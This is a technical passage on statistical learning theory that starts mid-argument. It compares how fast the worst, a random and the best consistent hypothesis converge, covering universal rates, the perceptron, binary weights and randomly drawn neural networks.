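On this class, one simple distribution produces the logarithm at every sample size. Let the probability of the number k be proportional to 1/k². Then r_n is the largest probability of any unseen number, and n·r_n grows like (ln n)/2. The median of n·r_n is about 4 after a million examples and nearly 10 after a trillion.

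For a general class, the construction places probability on widely spaced blocks of the sequence:

- Suppose a block has s points that share a probability m equally, and let n = s ln s/(2m). This is about half the number of draws needed to collect the whole block, so for large s the sample almost certainly misses some point of it.
- Make all the later blocks so light that their total probability is at most 1/n. With probability about 1/e, the sample misses them entirely.
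- When both happen, a hypothesis that is wrong at a missing point survives, so r_n is at least m/s, which equals ln s/(2n).
- If s is at least 1/m, then n is at most s³ and ln s is at least (ln n)/3, so r_n is at least ln n/(6n).

Each block does this at its own sample size, so under a single distribution E[r_n] is of order ln n / n for infinitely many n, though it may fall well below that in between.

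If there is no infinite star-eluder sequence centred at the target, the rate is 1/n. Hanneke and Xu's proof leaves out one example at a time, like the proof for the smallest consistent set. Draw n + 1 examples, and call an example unforced if some hypothesis agrees with the target on the other n and is wrong on this one. The last example is unforced exactly when some hypothesis in V_n mislabels it. Since the examples are interchangeable, the set of points that some survivor mislabels has mean probability

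E[number of unforced examples]/(n + 1).

For thresholds on [0, 1], the unforced examples are the target's nearest neighbours, at most one on each side. The formula then gives exactly the expected gap computed earlier.

The unforced examples always form a star set centred at the target. If larger and larger star sets kept a positive chance of turning up among later examples, they would turn up, and one could assemble them into an infinite star-eluder sequence. So, when no such sequence exists, there are numbers s and k, depending on the distribution and target, such that with probability at least 1/2 the first k examples leave a version space for which fresh examples almost surely contain no star set larger than s. Using half of the sample to reach this state, by the batch argument, and the other half for the count gives

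E[r_n] ≤ 2s/n + 2^(−⌊n/(2k)⌋).

Hanneke and Xu prove that every infinite class contains an infinite copy of at least one of the two running examples, thresholds and single points. Take an infinite eluder sequence, and for each k a hypothesis h_k that is right on the first k − 1 points and wrong at x_k. For each pair j < i, colour the pair red if h_j is right at x_i and blue if it is wrong. By Ramsey's theorem for infinite sets, there is an infinite subsequence whose pairs all have the same colour. If the colour is red, each h_j in the subsequence is wrong only at its own point, as with single-point sets. If it is blue, each h_j is right before its own point and wrong from there on, as with thresholds. An infinite star set is also an infinite star-eluder sequence, which rules out the rate 1/n, so any infinite class with that rate must contain the threshold pattern.

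### VC-eluder sequences and the four rates

In a VC-eluder sequence, the blocks again have 1, 2, 3, … points, but the version space left by the earlier blocks must shatter the next one. For example, suppose a countable set is divided into blocks of these sizes, H consists of all subsets of single blocks, and the target is the empty set. After the earlier blocks have appeared with label 0, every subset of the next block remains in the version space.

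The worst survivor can now be wrong on all the missing points of a block, instead of only one. Suppose 100 million points split a total probability of 0.1 equally. After a billion examples, each point is still missing with probability 1/e, so the worst survivor has error of about 0.037. With the same total probability, a larger block takes more examples to cover. Blocks can be as large as we like, so the worst survivor's error can decrease arbitrarily slowly.

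Every class of infinite VC dimension has an infinite VC-eluder sequence, which we can build much like an eluder sequence. At each step, we pick a set of the required size that the class shatters and split the class by how it labels that set. A union of finitely many classes of finite VC dimension has finite VC dimension, so at least one part still has infinite VC dimension, and we continue with that part. Conversely, a VC-eluder sequence contains shattered sets of every size, so a class of finite VC dimension cannot have one. For classes of finite VC dimension, the uniform guarantee already limits r_n to order ln n / n.

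The four cases compare with the uniform rates as follows.

| Class (at least three hypotheses) | Universal rate of r_n | Uniform rate of r_n | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | e^(−n) | 1/n | Aldo's 973 conjunctions |
| Infinite, no infinite star-eluder sequence | 1/n | 1/n or ln n / n | thresholds |
| Infinite star-eluder sequence, finite VC dimension | ln n / n | ln n / n | single points, half-planes |
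| Infinite VC dimension | arbitrarily slow, if r_n converges at all | no convergence to 0 | all subsets of the natural numbers |

The condition in the last row is necessary, as the finite subsets of [0, 1] with the whole interval showed.

A second theorem gives the rate for a single target c, over all distributions that make c realizable:

- exponential if there is no infinite eluder sequence centred at c;
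- 1/n if there is an infinite eluder sequence centred at c but no infinite star-eluder sequence;
- ln n / n if there is an infinite star-eluder sequence centred at c but no infinite VC-eluder sequence;
- arbitrarily slow if there is an infinite VC-eluder sequence centred at c.

### An infinite star number without the logarithm

The star number separates 1/n from ln n / n for uniform rates, but not here, because an infinite star number only requires star sets of every finite size. A star-eluder sequence also requires such sets to keep appearing around a single target as the data grows.

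Hanneke and Xu's counterexample again uses disjoint blocks, with k points in block k. For each point x in block k, the class contains one hypothesis, which labels x and every point in the earlier blocks 1 and everything else 0. Each block is a star set centred at the all-zeros concept, so the star number is infinite. Since the VC dimension is 2, the uniform rate is ln n / n.

When the distribution is fixed and every label is 0, a first example from block j eliminates every hypothesis that belongs to a later block, since those hypotheses label all of block j 1. Only finitely many hypotheses remain, so convergence is exponential. The uniform rate has a logarithm because an adversary can move P to a larger block whenever n grows. A single distribution can't produce that logarithm, because examples from a heavy early block eliminate the hypotheses that would have made later blocks difficult.

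The hardest target for this class is the all-ones concept. An example from block j with label 1 eliminates all hypotheses from earlier blocks, so the class behaves much like thresholds on the block numbers, and the exact universal rate is 1/n.

In other classes with the rate 1/n, no single constant in front of 1/n works for all distributions, even for large n. The star-eluder dimension is the largest s for which there is an infinite sequence of blocks of size s, each a star set for the version space left by the earlier blocks. If this dimension is finite, it bounds the constant once n is large enough. Hanneke and Xu also construct a class in which the dimension is infinite although no infinite star-eluder sequence exists. For every s, some distribution for that class keeps producing star sets of size s, and E[r_n] is at least of order ln s / n infinitely often, although the rate on each distribution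 is still 1/n.

It is unknown whether some simple number, comparable to the VC dimension, determines when an infinite star-eluder sequence exists.

### Comparison with the best learner

The error of the worst surviving hypothesis can shrink much more slowly than that of a well-chosen learner. Bousquet and colleagues showed that the best possible learner has one of only three universal rates: exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow. The conditions that determine which rate applies use trees instead of sequences.

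A Littlestone tree for H is a binary tree with a point at each node and a branch for each label of that point, where every finite path fits some hypothesis in H. The tree is infinite if every path continues forever. If H has no infinite Littlestone tree, some learner converges exponentially on every distribution. A VCL (Vapnik-Chervonenkis-Littlestone) tree has a set of points at each node, with one point at the root, two at each node on the next level, then three and so on, and a branch for every labelling of the set. If H has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, the best rate is 1/n. If H has an infinite VCL tree, every learner is arbitrarily slow on some distribution.

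Each path down an infinite Littlestone tree is an eluder sequence, and each path down an infinite VCL tree is a VC-eluder sequence. One such path is enough to slow the convergence of the worst concept left in the version space. The best learner is slow only if there is an entire infinite tree, so that the difficulty continues whatever the labels turn out to be.

| Class | Best learner | Worst surviving hypothesis |
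|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the natural numbers | e^(−n) | 1/n |
| Single points of the natural numbers | e^(−n) | ln n / n |
| Subsets of single blocks | e^(−n) | arbitrarily slow |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1/n | 1/n |
| Thresholds on the real line, plus single points of a separate countable set | 1/n | ln n / n |
| Thresholds on the real line, plus subsets of single blocks elsewhere | 1/n | arbitrarily slow |

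One rule achieves the exponential rate in the top three rows. It predicts 0 everywhere until a positive example appears, then outputs any consistent hypothesis. A positive example leaves only finitely many hypotheses in each of these classes: the thresholds up to that number, one single-point set, or the subsets of one finite block. If the target's positive points have total probability p > 0, the chance of seeing none of them in n examples is (1 − p)^n. If p = 0, predicting 0 is correct with probability 1.

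In all three classes, the version space converges slowly only when there are no positive examples. Many surviving hypotheses then label some unseen points 1, and a consistent learner might output any of them. The rule avoids this by predicting with the all-zeros concept, which need not belong to H.

### How the version space becomes simpler

The constant in front of the rate can also be much smaller than the VC dimension suggests, because the version space becomes simpler as data accumulate. *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning* (Devale, Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gives an example whose domain consists of M special points and the natural numbers. The class contains every subset of the special points and every set containing exactly one natural number. It shatters the special points, so its VC dimension is M.

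Suppose M = 1,000, the special points share 1% of the probability equally, and the rest is spread over the natural numbers in proportion to 1/k². Let the target be the empty set. After 100,000 examples, about 37% of the special points are still missing, and the worst survivor labels them all 1, for an error of about 0.0037. After a million examples, all 1,000 have appeared in 96% of runs, and the remaining survivors are single natural numbers, a family of VC dimension 1. After two million, r_n is typically about 0.000002, while the uniform guarantee for VC dimension 1,000, with δ = 0.05, still gives an error bound of 0.013. The same formula with dimension 1, applied only to the second million examples, gives 0.000055.

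The ordinary VC dimension of the version space does not have to fall. If the special points have probability 0, none of them ever appears, and the version space shatters all M of them as long as every label is 0. This does not affect r_n. The relevant quantity is the distributional VC dimension of a class V under P, which is the largest k such that V shatters k random points from P with positive probability. In this case it is at most 1. Hanneke and Xu describe the fall in terms of the ordinary VC dimension, which is not quite right, but their bounds still hold because the double-sample proof counts only the labellings of points that can appear.

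The distributional dimension falls to a level that depends on H alone. This level, the uncentred VC-eluder dimension of H, is the largest D for which there is an infinite sequence of blocks of D points such that each block is shattered by hypotheses that agree on all earlier blocks. It is at most d, is 0 exactly when H is finite, and is infinite exactly when d is. In the example with special points, only pairs of special points are shattered, and there are at most M/2 disjoint pairs, so D = 1 however large M is.

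"Uncentred" means that the labels on the earlier blocks may differ from one block to the next. The centred version, used by Hanneke and Xu, requires one labelling throughout. Devale and colleagues show that the two dimensions are equal when there are two labels. A block of D points has only 2^D labellings, so infinitely many of the later blocks must share one of them. Keeping those blocks and repeating the step produces a sequence with a single labelling.

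For m points drawn from P, each way H can label them leaves a version space, so there are at most 2^m version spaces. By the exhaustion lemma, which Devale and colleagues credit to Nataly Brukhim and co-authors, the probability that all of them have distributional VC dimension at most D tends to 1 as m grows.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, with positive probability over the sample, every version space shatters D + 1 fresh points with positive probability. We divide the rest of the sample into groups of D + 1 points. By the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, the current version space shatters infinitely many of these groups. We choose one, then repeat the argument with the smaller version space that remains after that group. The members of each version space agree on all earlier points, so the chosen groups form an infinite sequence of shattered blocks of size D + 1, which contradicts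 the definition of D.

Because the lemma covers all labellings at once, the number of examples it requires depends on P but not on the target. Once that number has arrived, the usual guarantee applies with D in place of d. In Hanneke and Xu's form, for 1 ≤ D < ∞,

E[r_n] ≤ 28 D log₂ n / n + 2^(−⌊n/(2κ)⌋),

where κ is a number of examples after which the dimension has fallen to D with probability at least 1/2. The distribution thus decides how long the fall takes, and for large n the class alone sets the constant. If the special points in the example shared a thousandth as much probability, the fall would take about a thousand times as many examples. The dependence on D is necessary, since some distribution and target keep E[r_n] at or above D/(18n) infinitely often.

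For the best learner, the logarithm disappears as well. In *Marginal-Nonuniform PAC Learnability*, Hanneke, Moran and Thiessen (2025) studied guarantees whose constants may depend on the distribution P of the instances but must hold for all targets at once. In Benedek and Itai's earlier setting, the constants may depend only on the target. According to Devale and colleagues' summary of the 2025 result, a class has an exponential, linear or arbitrarily slow rate in this setting, and the optimal rate in the linear case is D/n. The worst-case theory has d/n, so the constant for the class with special points drops from M to 1. Brukhim and co-authors extended the characterisation to problems with more than two labels.

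This setting suits cases where the unlabelled data are fixed before the task is. Devale and colleagues describe an email provider that has a large archive of messages and may later want to filter spam, detect phishing or flag urgent messages. The archive fixes P, and each task supplies a different target.

Labels from real users contain errors, which soon leave the version space empty. Devale and colleagues still use version spaces in their learner, but build them from small random subsamples. If the best hypothesis makes few mistakes, such a subsample has a good chance of containing none of them. Its version space then still contains the best hypothesis, and if the subsample is large enough, that version space has distributional VC dimension at most D. The learner cannot identify which subsamples are free of mistakes, so it trains a candidate on every subsample that some hypothesis fits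 exactly, then weights the candidates by their performance on fresh data.

The convergence rate depends on the error the learner is compared with. If the learner must match the best hypothesis in H up to a vanishing term, knowing P does not help, and the optimal excess error is of order √(d/n). If the learner may have error up to 1 + λ times that of the best hypothesis, for a fixed λ between 0 and 1, the excess over this larger target falls to order D/(λn), plus an exponentially small term that depends on P. For example, if the best error is 1% and λ = 0.1, the target is 1.1%.

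## How close is a typical surviving hypothesis, compared with the worst one?

The worst surviving error r_n is the error of a learner that always picks the worst hypothesis that fits the sample. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire pointed out in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory* (1994) that such learners seem unlikely in practice. They studied a learner, which physicists call the Gibbs algorithm, that draws a hypothesis at random from the version space in proportion to a prior distribution over H. This is the same as drawing hypotheses from the prior until one fits the sample. A second learner, the Bayes vote, labels each new point the way the larger share of the surviving volume does. Its predictions need not match any single member of H.

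Thresholds under a uniform distribution and a uniform prior allow an exact comparison. The surviving thresholds fill the gap around the target, which extends L_n below it and R_n above it. The vote amounts to choosing the midpoint, whose error is |L_n − R_n|/2. For large n, the mean errors are

- 1/(2n) for the vote,
- 2/(3n) for a random survivor,
- 3/(2n) for the worst survivor.

Here the choice of survivor changes only the constant. For other classes it can decide whether the learner converges at all.

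### Counting mistakes in bits

Suppose the target is itself drawn from the prior, and fix the instances in any order. Before the label of the next instance arrives, let q be the share of the surviving volume that labels it 1. The target is a random survivor too, so its label is 1 with probability q, and a second random survivor disagrees with it with probability 2q(1 − q). The true label multiplies the volume by q if it is 1 and by 1 − q if it is 0. On average, −log₂ of the volume therefore grows by

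H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

which is the information in the label, measured in bits. For every q, 2q(1 − q) is at most H(q)/2, with equality at q = 1/2. Each expected mistake therefore comes with at least two bits of information about the target. If the learner draws a fresh survivor for each of the first n predictions, adding up gives

expected mistakes ≤ ½ E[−log₂(volume of V_n)].

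The instances x_1, …, x_n divide H into groups of hypotheses with the same labels. If a group has prior weight p_j, the target lies in it with probability p_j, and the volume of V_n is then p_j. The expectation on the right is thus −Σ p_j log₂ p_j, the entropy of the labels. The entropy of N groups is at most log₂ N, and the growth function limits N to (en/d)^d when n ≥ d. The result is

expected mistakes ≤ (d/2) log₂(en/d).

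For d = 10 and n = 1,000, the labels carry at most 81 bits, so a random survivor makes at most about 40 mistakes in its first 1,000 predictions. For thresholds with uniform instances, a random survivor makes 4.3 mistakes on average in 1,000 predictions. Half the entropy of the labels is 4.7, and the formula with d = 1 gives a bound of 5.7.

When instances are drawn independently from one distribution, the bound on the total also limits the error at each step. Haussler and colleagues prove that the average information in a label never increases as the sample grows. This is because two consecutive instances are equally likely to arrive in either order, and a label is, on average, at least as predictable when it comes second. The error at the n-th prediction is therefore at most 1/n of the bound on the total, or 4% in the example.

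A different argument removes the logarithm. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth constructed a randomised learner whose probability of a mistake on the n-th example is at most d/n for every target. If the target comes from the prior, no learner has a lower average error than the Bayes vote, so the vote's error is also at most d/n. A random survivor errs at most twice as often, because 2q(1 − q) is at most twice the smaller of q and 1 − q. Its average error is therefore at most 2d/n, or 2% in the example. The general bound on r_n at the same sample size, with 95% confidence, is 19%.

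The bound on r_n covers every target and every survivor, while the information bound averages over both. The information bound can therefore be useful even when the VC dimension is infinite. For finite unions of intervals under the uniform distribution on [0, 1], r_n stays at 1 for every target. Suppose, though, that a prior chooses s intervals with probability 2^(−s) and then places them at random. Haussler and colleagues show that the entropy of the labels is at most the entropy of s (2 bits) plus log₂(n + 1) times the average VC dimension (4). Predicting with a random survivor therefore gives at most 21 mistakes on average in the first 1,000 predictions.

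### Targets with little prior weight

These guarantees are averages over targets drawn from the prior, but a learner usually faces one fixed target. Let s_i be the fraction of surviving hypotheses, by volume, that label the i-th instance correctly. A random survivor mislabels that instance with probability 1 − s_i, which is at most −ln s_i. The product of s_1 through s_n is the volume of V_n, so the expected number of mistakes on the first n instances is at most ln(1/volume). If the target has prior weight p, the volume never falls below p, so the expected number of mistakes over an infinite sequence of instances, in any order, is at most ln(1/p).

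For independent examples there is also a bound at each sample size. The hypotheses with error above ε together keep an average prior weight of at most (1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn), and the volume of the whole version space is at least p. A random survivor therefore has error above ε with probability at most e^(−εn)/p, and

n ≥ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples bring its error down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the formula for finite classes with 1/p in place of |H|.

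In the earlier example of finite sets with the all-ones target and half the prior weight on that target, r_n is 1 for every n, but a random surviving hypothesis makes fewer than 0.7 mistakes on average over the whole sequence.

A small p makes the guarantee weak, and a random survivor can do nearly as badly as the guarantee allows. In the coupon-collector example with 100 single-point sets and the empty set as target, give all 101 hypotheses equal weight. While m points are missing from the sample, m + 1 hypotheses survive, and all but one of them have error 1/100. A random survivor differs from the target with probability m/(m + 1), so it does almost as badly as the worst one until few points are missing. After 461 examples, its mean error is about 0.0036, and the mean of r_n is about 0.0062. Over the whole sequence it makes 4.2 mistakes on average, close to the limit of ln 101 = 4.6. On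 this target, the coupon-collector logarithm affects the random survivor as well as the worst one. The averages over the prior hide this because the empty set is the target only once in 101 draws, and for any other target the error disappears as soon as the one positive point turns up.

Haussler and colleagues also treat a learner whose prior is wrong. When the target is drawn from a distribution Q but the learner uses the prior P, the expected number of mistakes is at most ln 2 times the sum of the entropy of the labels under Q and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learner's probabilities for the labels are from the true ones. The divergence can be arbitrarily large. But if the VC dimension d is finite and the prior gives some weight to every possible version space, the mean error is still at most about (d/n) ln(n/d), a bound that holds for every consistent learner.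 A bad prior can therefore add a logarithmic factor to the error but cannot prevent convergence. There is no similar guarantee when the VC dimension is infinite.

Under a continuous prior, each hypothesis has weight 0, so we replace p with the total weight of the hypotheses whose error is well below 1/n. Most of these survive n examples, so the replacement works up to constants. For thresholds under a uniform prior, this weight is of order 1/n, which gives a bound of order ln n / n. The true mean error is 2/(3n), so this method can give a bound that is too large by a factor of order ln n.

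### The perceptron

Statistical physics gives the exact typical error in high dimension for the perceptron, which labels a point x by the sign of a weighted sum of its coordinates. The hypotheses are the half-spaces in d dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin, a class of VC dimension d. The prior and the instance distribution are both uniform over directions. Both d and n tend to infinity, with a fixed number of examples per weight, α = n/d.

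The error of a half-space is its angle to the target divided by π. Given the data, the target is another random member of the version space, so its angle to a random survivor behaves like the angle between two random survivors. In high dimension, the cosine of this angle approaches a value R that depends only on α. The replica method, a heuristic technique from physics for averaging the logarithm of a volume over random samples, gives 1 − R ≈ 1.93/α² for large α. The error of a random survivor is therefore about 0.62/α, or 0.62d/n.

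The vote's error is smaller than a typical survivor's by a factor of √2, because the vote behaves like the half-space that points along the average of all the survivors' directions. Any two survivors have cosine R, so the average direction has length √R, and its cosine with the target is R/√R = √R. When R is close to 1, 1 − √R is about half of 1 − R. The square of a small angle is proportional to one minus its cosine, so the vote's angle is smaller by a factor of √2, and its error is about 0.44/α. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues report both constants in *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods* and compare them with the general bounds of 2d/n and d/n.

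For large α, doubling the sample shrinks the version space's volume by a factor of about 2^d, so the next label provides about 1.44/α bits of information. Half of that, 0.72/α, is an information-theoretic upper bound on the error of a randomly chosen surviving hypothesis, and it is about 15% above the true value.

Engel and Van den Broeck (1993), in *Systems that can learn from examples*, used the replica method to calculate the largest error among perceptrons with zero training error, and compared it with the VC bound. Balcan and Long's theorem for half-spaces shows that this error is of order 1/α, and a comparison inequality for Gaussian processes that Yehoram Gordon proved in the 1980s gives a constant.

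The argument goes as follows. Write the direction of a half-space at angle φ to the target as cos φ times the target's direction plus sin φ times a unit vector u at right angles to it. For each example, let z_i be its component along the target's direction. The half-space fits the sample only if u satisfies n random inequalities, one for each example, in which a normal variable has to exceed −|z_i| cot φ. By Gordon's inequality, with probability close to 1 no u satisfies them all if the mean of (t − |z| cot φ)², counted only where t > |z| cot φ, exceeds d/n. Here t and z are independent standard normal variables. Working out the mean shows that a half-space at angle φ can survive only if

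(φ − sin φ cos φ)/(π sin² φ) ≤ 1/α.

For small φ the left-hand side is about 2φ/(3π), so the worst surviving error is at most about 1.5/α. At φ = π/2 the left-hand side equals 1/2, which corresponds to two examples per weight. This limit is exact because the labels are random relative to a half-space at right angles to the target, and Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a perceptron can fit random labels up to about two examples per weight.

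| Examples per weight (α) | Bayes vote | Random survivor | Worst survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 24% | 50% |
| 20 | 2.2% | 3.1% | at most 7.4% |
| large | 0.44/α | 0.62/α | at most 1.5/α |

For large α, then, the worst perceptron that fits the data has at most about 2.4 times the error of a typical one.

A cruder worst-case analysis gives a much weaker guarantee. *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (Abbara, Aubin and colleagues, 2019) studies the Rademacher complexity of the perceptron, which measures how well the class can fit random labels. It equals 1 minus twice the smallest training error that any hypothesis achieves on such labels, and it bounds the gap between true error and training error for all hypotheses at once. For the perceptron it stays at 1, which makes the bound useless, up to α = 2 examples per weight, and then falls only as 1/√α. Halving this bound therefore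 takes four times as many examples, while halving the typical error takes twice as many. The worst surviving hypothesis's error also falls as 1/α, so the difference between worst and typical survivors explains little of this contrast, although Abbara and colleagues present it as a sign that the worst-case bound misses typical behaviour. The Rademacher bound is weaker mainly because it must cover hypotheses that do not fit the sample and makes no use of the fact that the labels come from a perceptron.

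### Binary weights and the sudden collapse

If each of the d weights must be +1 or −1, there are only 2^d hypotheses. A label carries at most one bit, so identifying the target takes at least one example per weight. In 1990 Géza Györgyi used the replica method to find that a random surviving hypothesis's error falls to about 25%, then drops abruptly to 0 at about 1.25 examples per weight. At that point the labels have carried d bits in total, an average of about 0.8 bits each.

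Counting hypotheses shows why the error jumps. A weight vector that differs from the target in a small share f of its weights has error of about (2/π)√f. This is much larger than f, so samples quickly eliminate the target's close neighbours, which are also comparatively few. Vectors at a moderate distance are far more numerous, and enough of them survive to make up most of the version space. The last to be eliminated differ from the target in about 15% of their weights, which corresponds to an error of about 25%. No closer vectors survive by then, so only the target remains.

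The same count gives a rigorous bound on the worst survivor. The number of vectors at distance f grows exponentially in d, and each survives with probability (1 − ε)^n, where ε is its error. Above about 1.45 examples per weight, the expected number of wrong survivors tends to 0 at every distance, so r_n = 0 with probability tending to 1. The worst survivor's error therefore reaches 0 at most slightly later than the typical survivor's.

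Jean Barbier and co-authors proved the physicists' formulas in 2019 for a broad family of models that includes the perceptron with either kind of weight. They put the transition for binary weights at about 1.249 examples per weight, but the efficient message-passing algorithm they studied finds the target only above about 1.49. Between the two values, the data determine the target, but this algorithm does not find it.

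### Neural networks drawn at random

The worst surviving hypothesis is least informative for neural networks. Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors showed in 2017 that standard image classifiers can fit random labels on 50,000 training images. A network of that size can therefore fit correct labels on half of a large image set and wrong labels on the other half. If a learner saw only the first half, its version space would include such a network, so there is no useful bound on r_n. Trained networks still classify new images well.

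One explanation is that gradient descent, the usual training method, steers towards networks that generalise. Ping-yeh Chiang and co-authors tested this in 2023 by training networks without it. Their "guess-and-check" method repeatedly draws all the weights at random until a network classifies every training example correctly. This is the Gibbs algorithm with a uniform prior on the weights. They also tried a search that changes weights without gradients. On small training sets, both methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent.

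The method only works for small samples because the average number of draws needed to find a fitting network is 1 divided by the volume of the version space. If each label carries half a bit of information, fitting 40 examples takes about a million draws, and fitting 80 takes about a trillion. The experiments are evidence that typical networks that fit the data generalise from few examples, but the method cannot test this on training sets of ordinary size.

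Gon Buzaglo and co-authors gave a theoretical reason in 2024. They proved that if weights take finitely many values and a narrow teacher network produces the labels, a much wider network chosen at random from those that fit the examples typically generalises. The number of examples required is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the teacher needs, and the size of the wide network matters much less. This happens because a uniform prior over weights is far from uniform over functions. A simple function leaves most weights free, so a large share of all weight settings compute it.

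The bound in terms of the target's prior weight p can require far fewer examples than the bound that counts every network. Suppose a network has 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, each with 100 input weights, a bias, an output weight and a scale factor that multiplies its output. Suppose also that each of these 103,000 parameters takes one of 16 values, including 0. If the teacher has ten hidden neurons, a random network reproduces it when the 1,030 parameters in ten of its neurons have the right values and the scale factors of the other 990 neurons are 0. The remaining parameters can be anything, so p is at least 16^(−2,020), and about 112,000 examples are enough for error 0.05 with probability 95%. The bound that counts all 16^103,000 networks would require 5.7 million.

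This argument depends on a simple teacher and on an architecture in which a single parameter can switch off a spare neuron. Without the scale factors, switching off a spare neuron means removing its output weight or its influence on later layers, which can require fixing many more values in deeper networks. In 2024, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein compared random fitting networks with trained ones, again on small samples. Extra width improved the trained networks but not the random ones, so Peleg and Hein attributed that benefit to gradient descent. Extra depth harmed both about equally, which they attributed to the architecture. A typical survivor can thus be good but still worse than the network that training finds.

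### Where a random survivor loses a logarithm

Even in a class of low VC dimension, choosing uniformly among the hypotheses that fit can be a poor rule. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, considers learners that must get a whole sequence of steps right, such as every step of a written chain of reasoning. In one case, each example is a list of up to T points. The learner sees the correct label of every point on the training lists, but its prediction for a new list counts as wrong if any of the labels is wrong. The best learner needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε lists, however long the lists are. Li proves that a uniformly random consistent hypothesis can need on the order of d log T / ε lists.

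The construction uses d blocks of points. Each block contains one point for every string of b bits, where b is log₂ T rounded down. A hypothesis may assign the label 1 to at most one point in each block, so the class has VC dimension d. The target labels every point 0. Each block has one rare list per bit position, containing all the block's points whose strings have a 1 in that position. The db rare lists share a total probability of 8ε, and a harmless one-point list has the remaining probability.

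If u of a block's b lists are missing from the sample, the strings that can still carry a label of 1 are the 2^u strings with a 0 in every position whose list has appeared. Half of these have a 1 in any given missing position. A random survivor picks one of the 2^u strings or none, each with equal probability, so it is wrong on each missing list with probability at least 1/3. To have low error, it must have seen most of the db rare lists, which requires a sample of order db/ε. With d = 10, lists of up to 1,024 points and ε = 0.01, a random survivor trained on 312 lists has error above 1% with probability at least 1/8.

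The target's small prior weight is again the cause. The class has (2^b + 1)^d hypotheses, so ln(1/p) = d ln(2^b + 1), which is of order db. The general bound for a random survivor, (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ))/ε, therefore matches Li's lower bound up to a constant at any fixed confidence level. A prior that gave half its weight to the all-zeros hypothesis would remove the difficulty for this target.

Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*, study the log n factor using a different measure of information. A coin flip decides which member of each of n pairs of examples goes into the training sample, and they measure how much the learner's errors on all 2n examples reveal about the flips. A learner that is right on every training example and wrong on every other one reveals all n flips. For any consistent learner, counting labellings shows that the information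 is at most of order d log n, and dividing by n gives a bound on the expected error. As with the error rate earlier, no rule restricted to hypotheses in H can avoid the log n factor for every class, so no choice of prior for the Gibbs algorithm can avoid it for every class.

Hanneke and Wang avoid it by shuffling the sample, splitting it into five parts, training a learner with optimal expected error on each part, and taking a majority vote. This reduces the information to order d, which recovers the optimal expected error of order d/n. The vote may misclassify some of its training examples, at an average rate of order d/n, so it may disagree with every member of the version space even on the sample.
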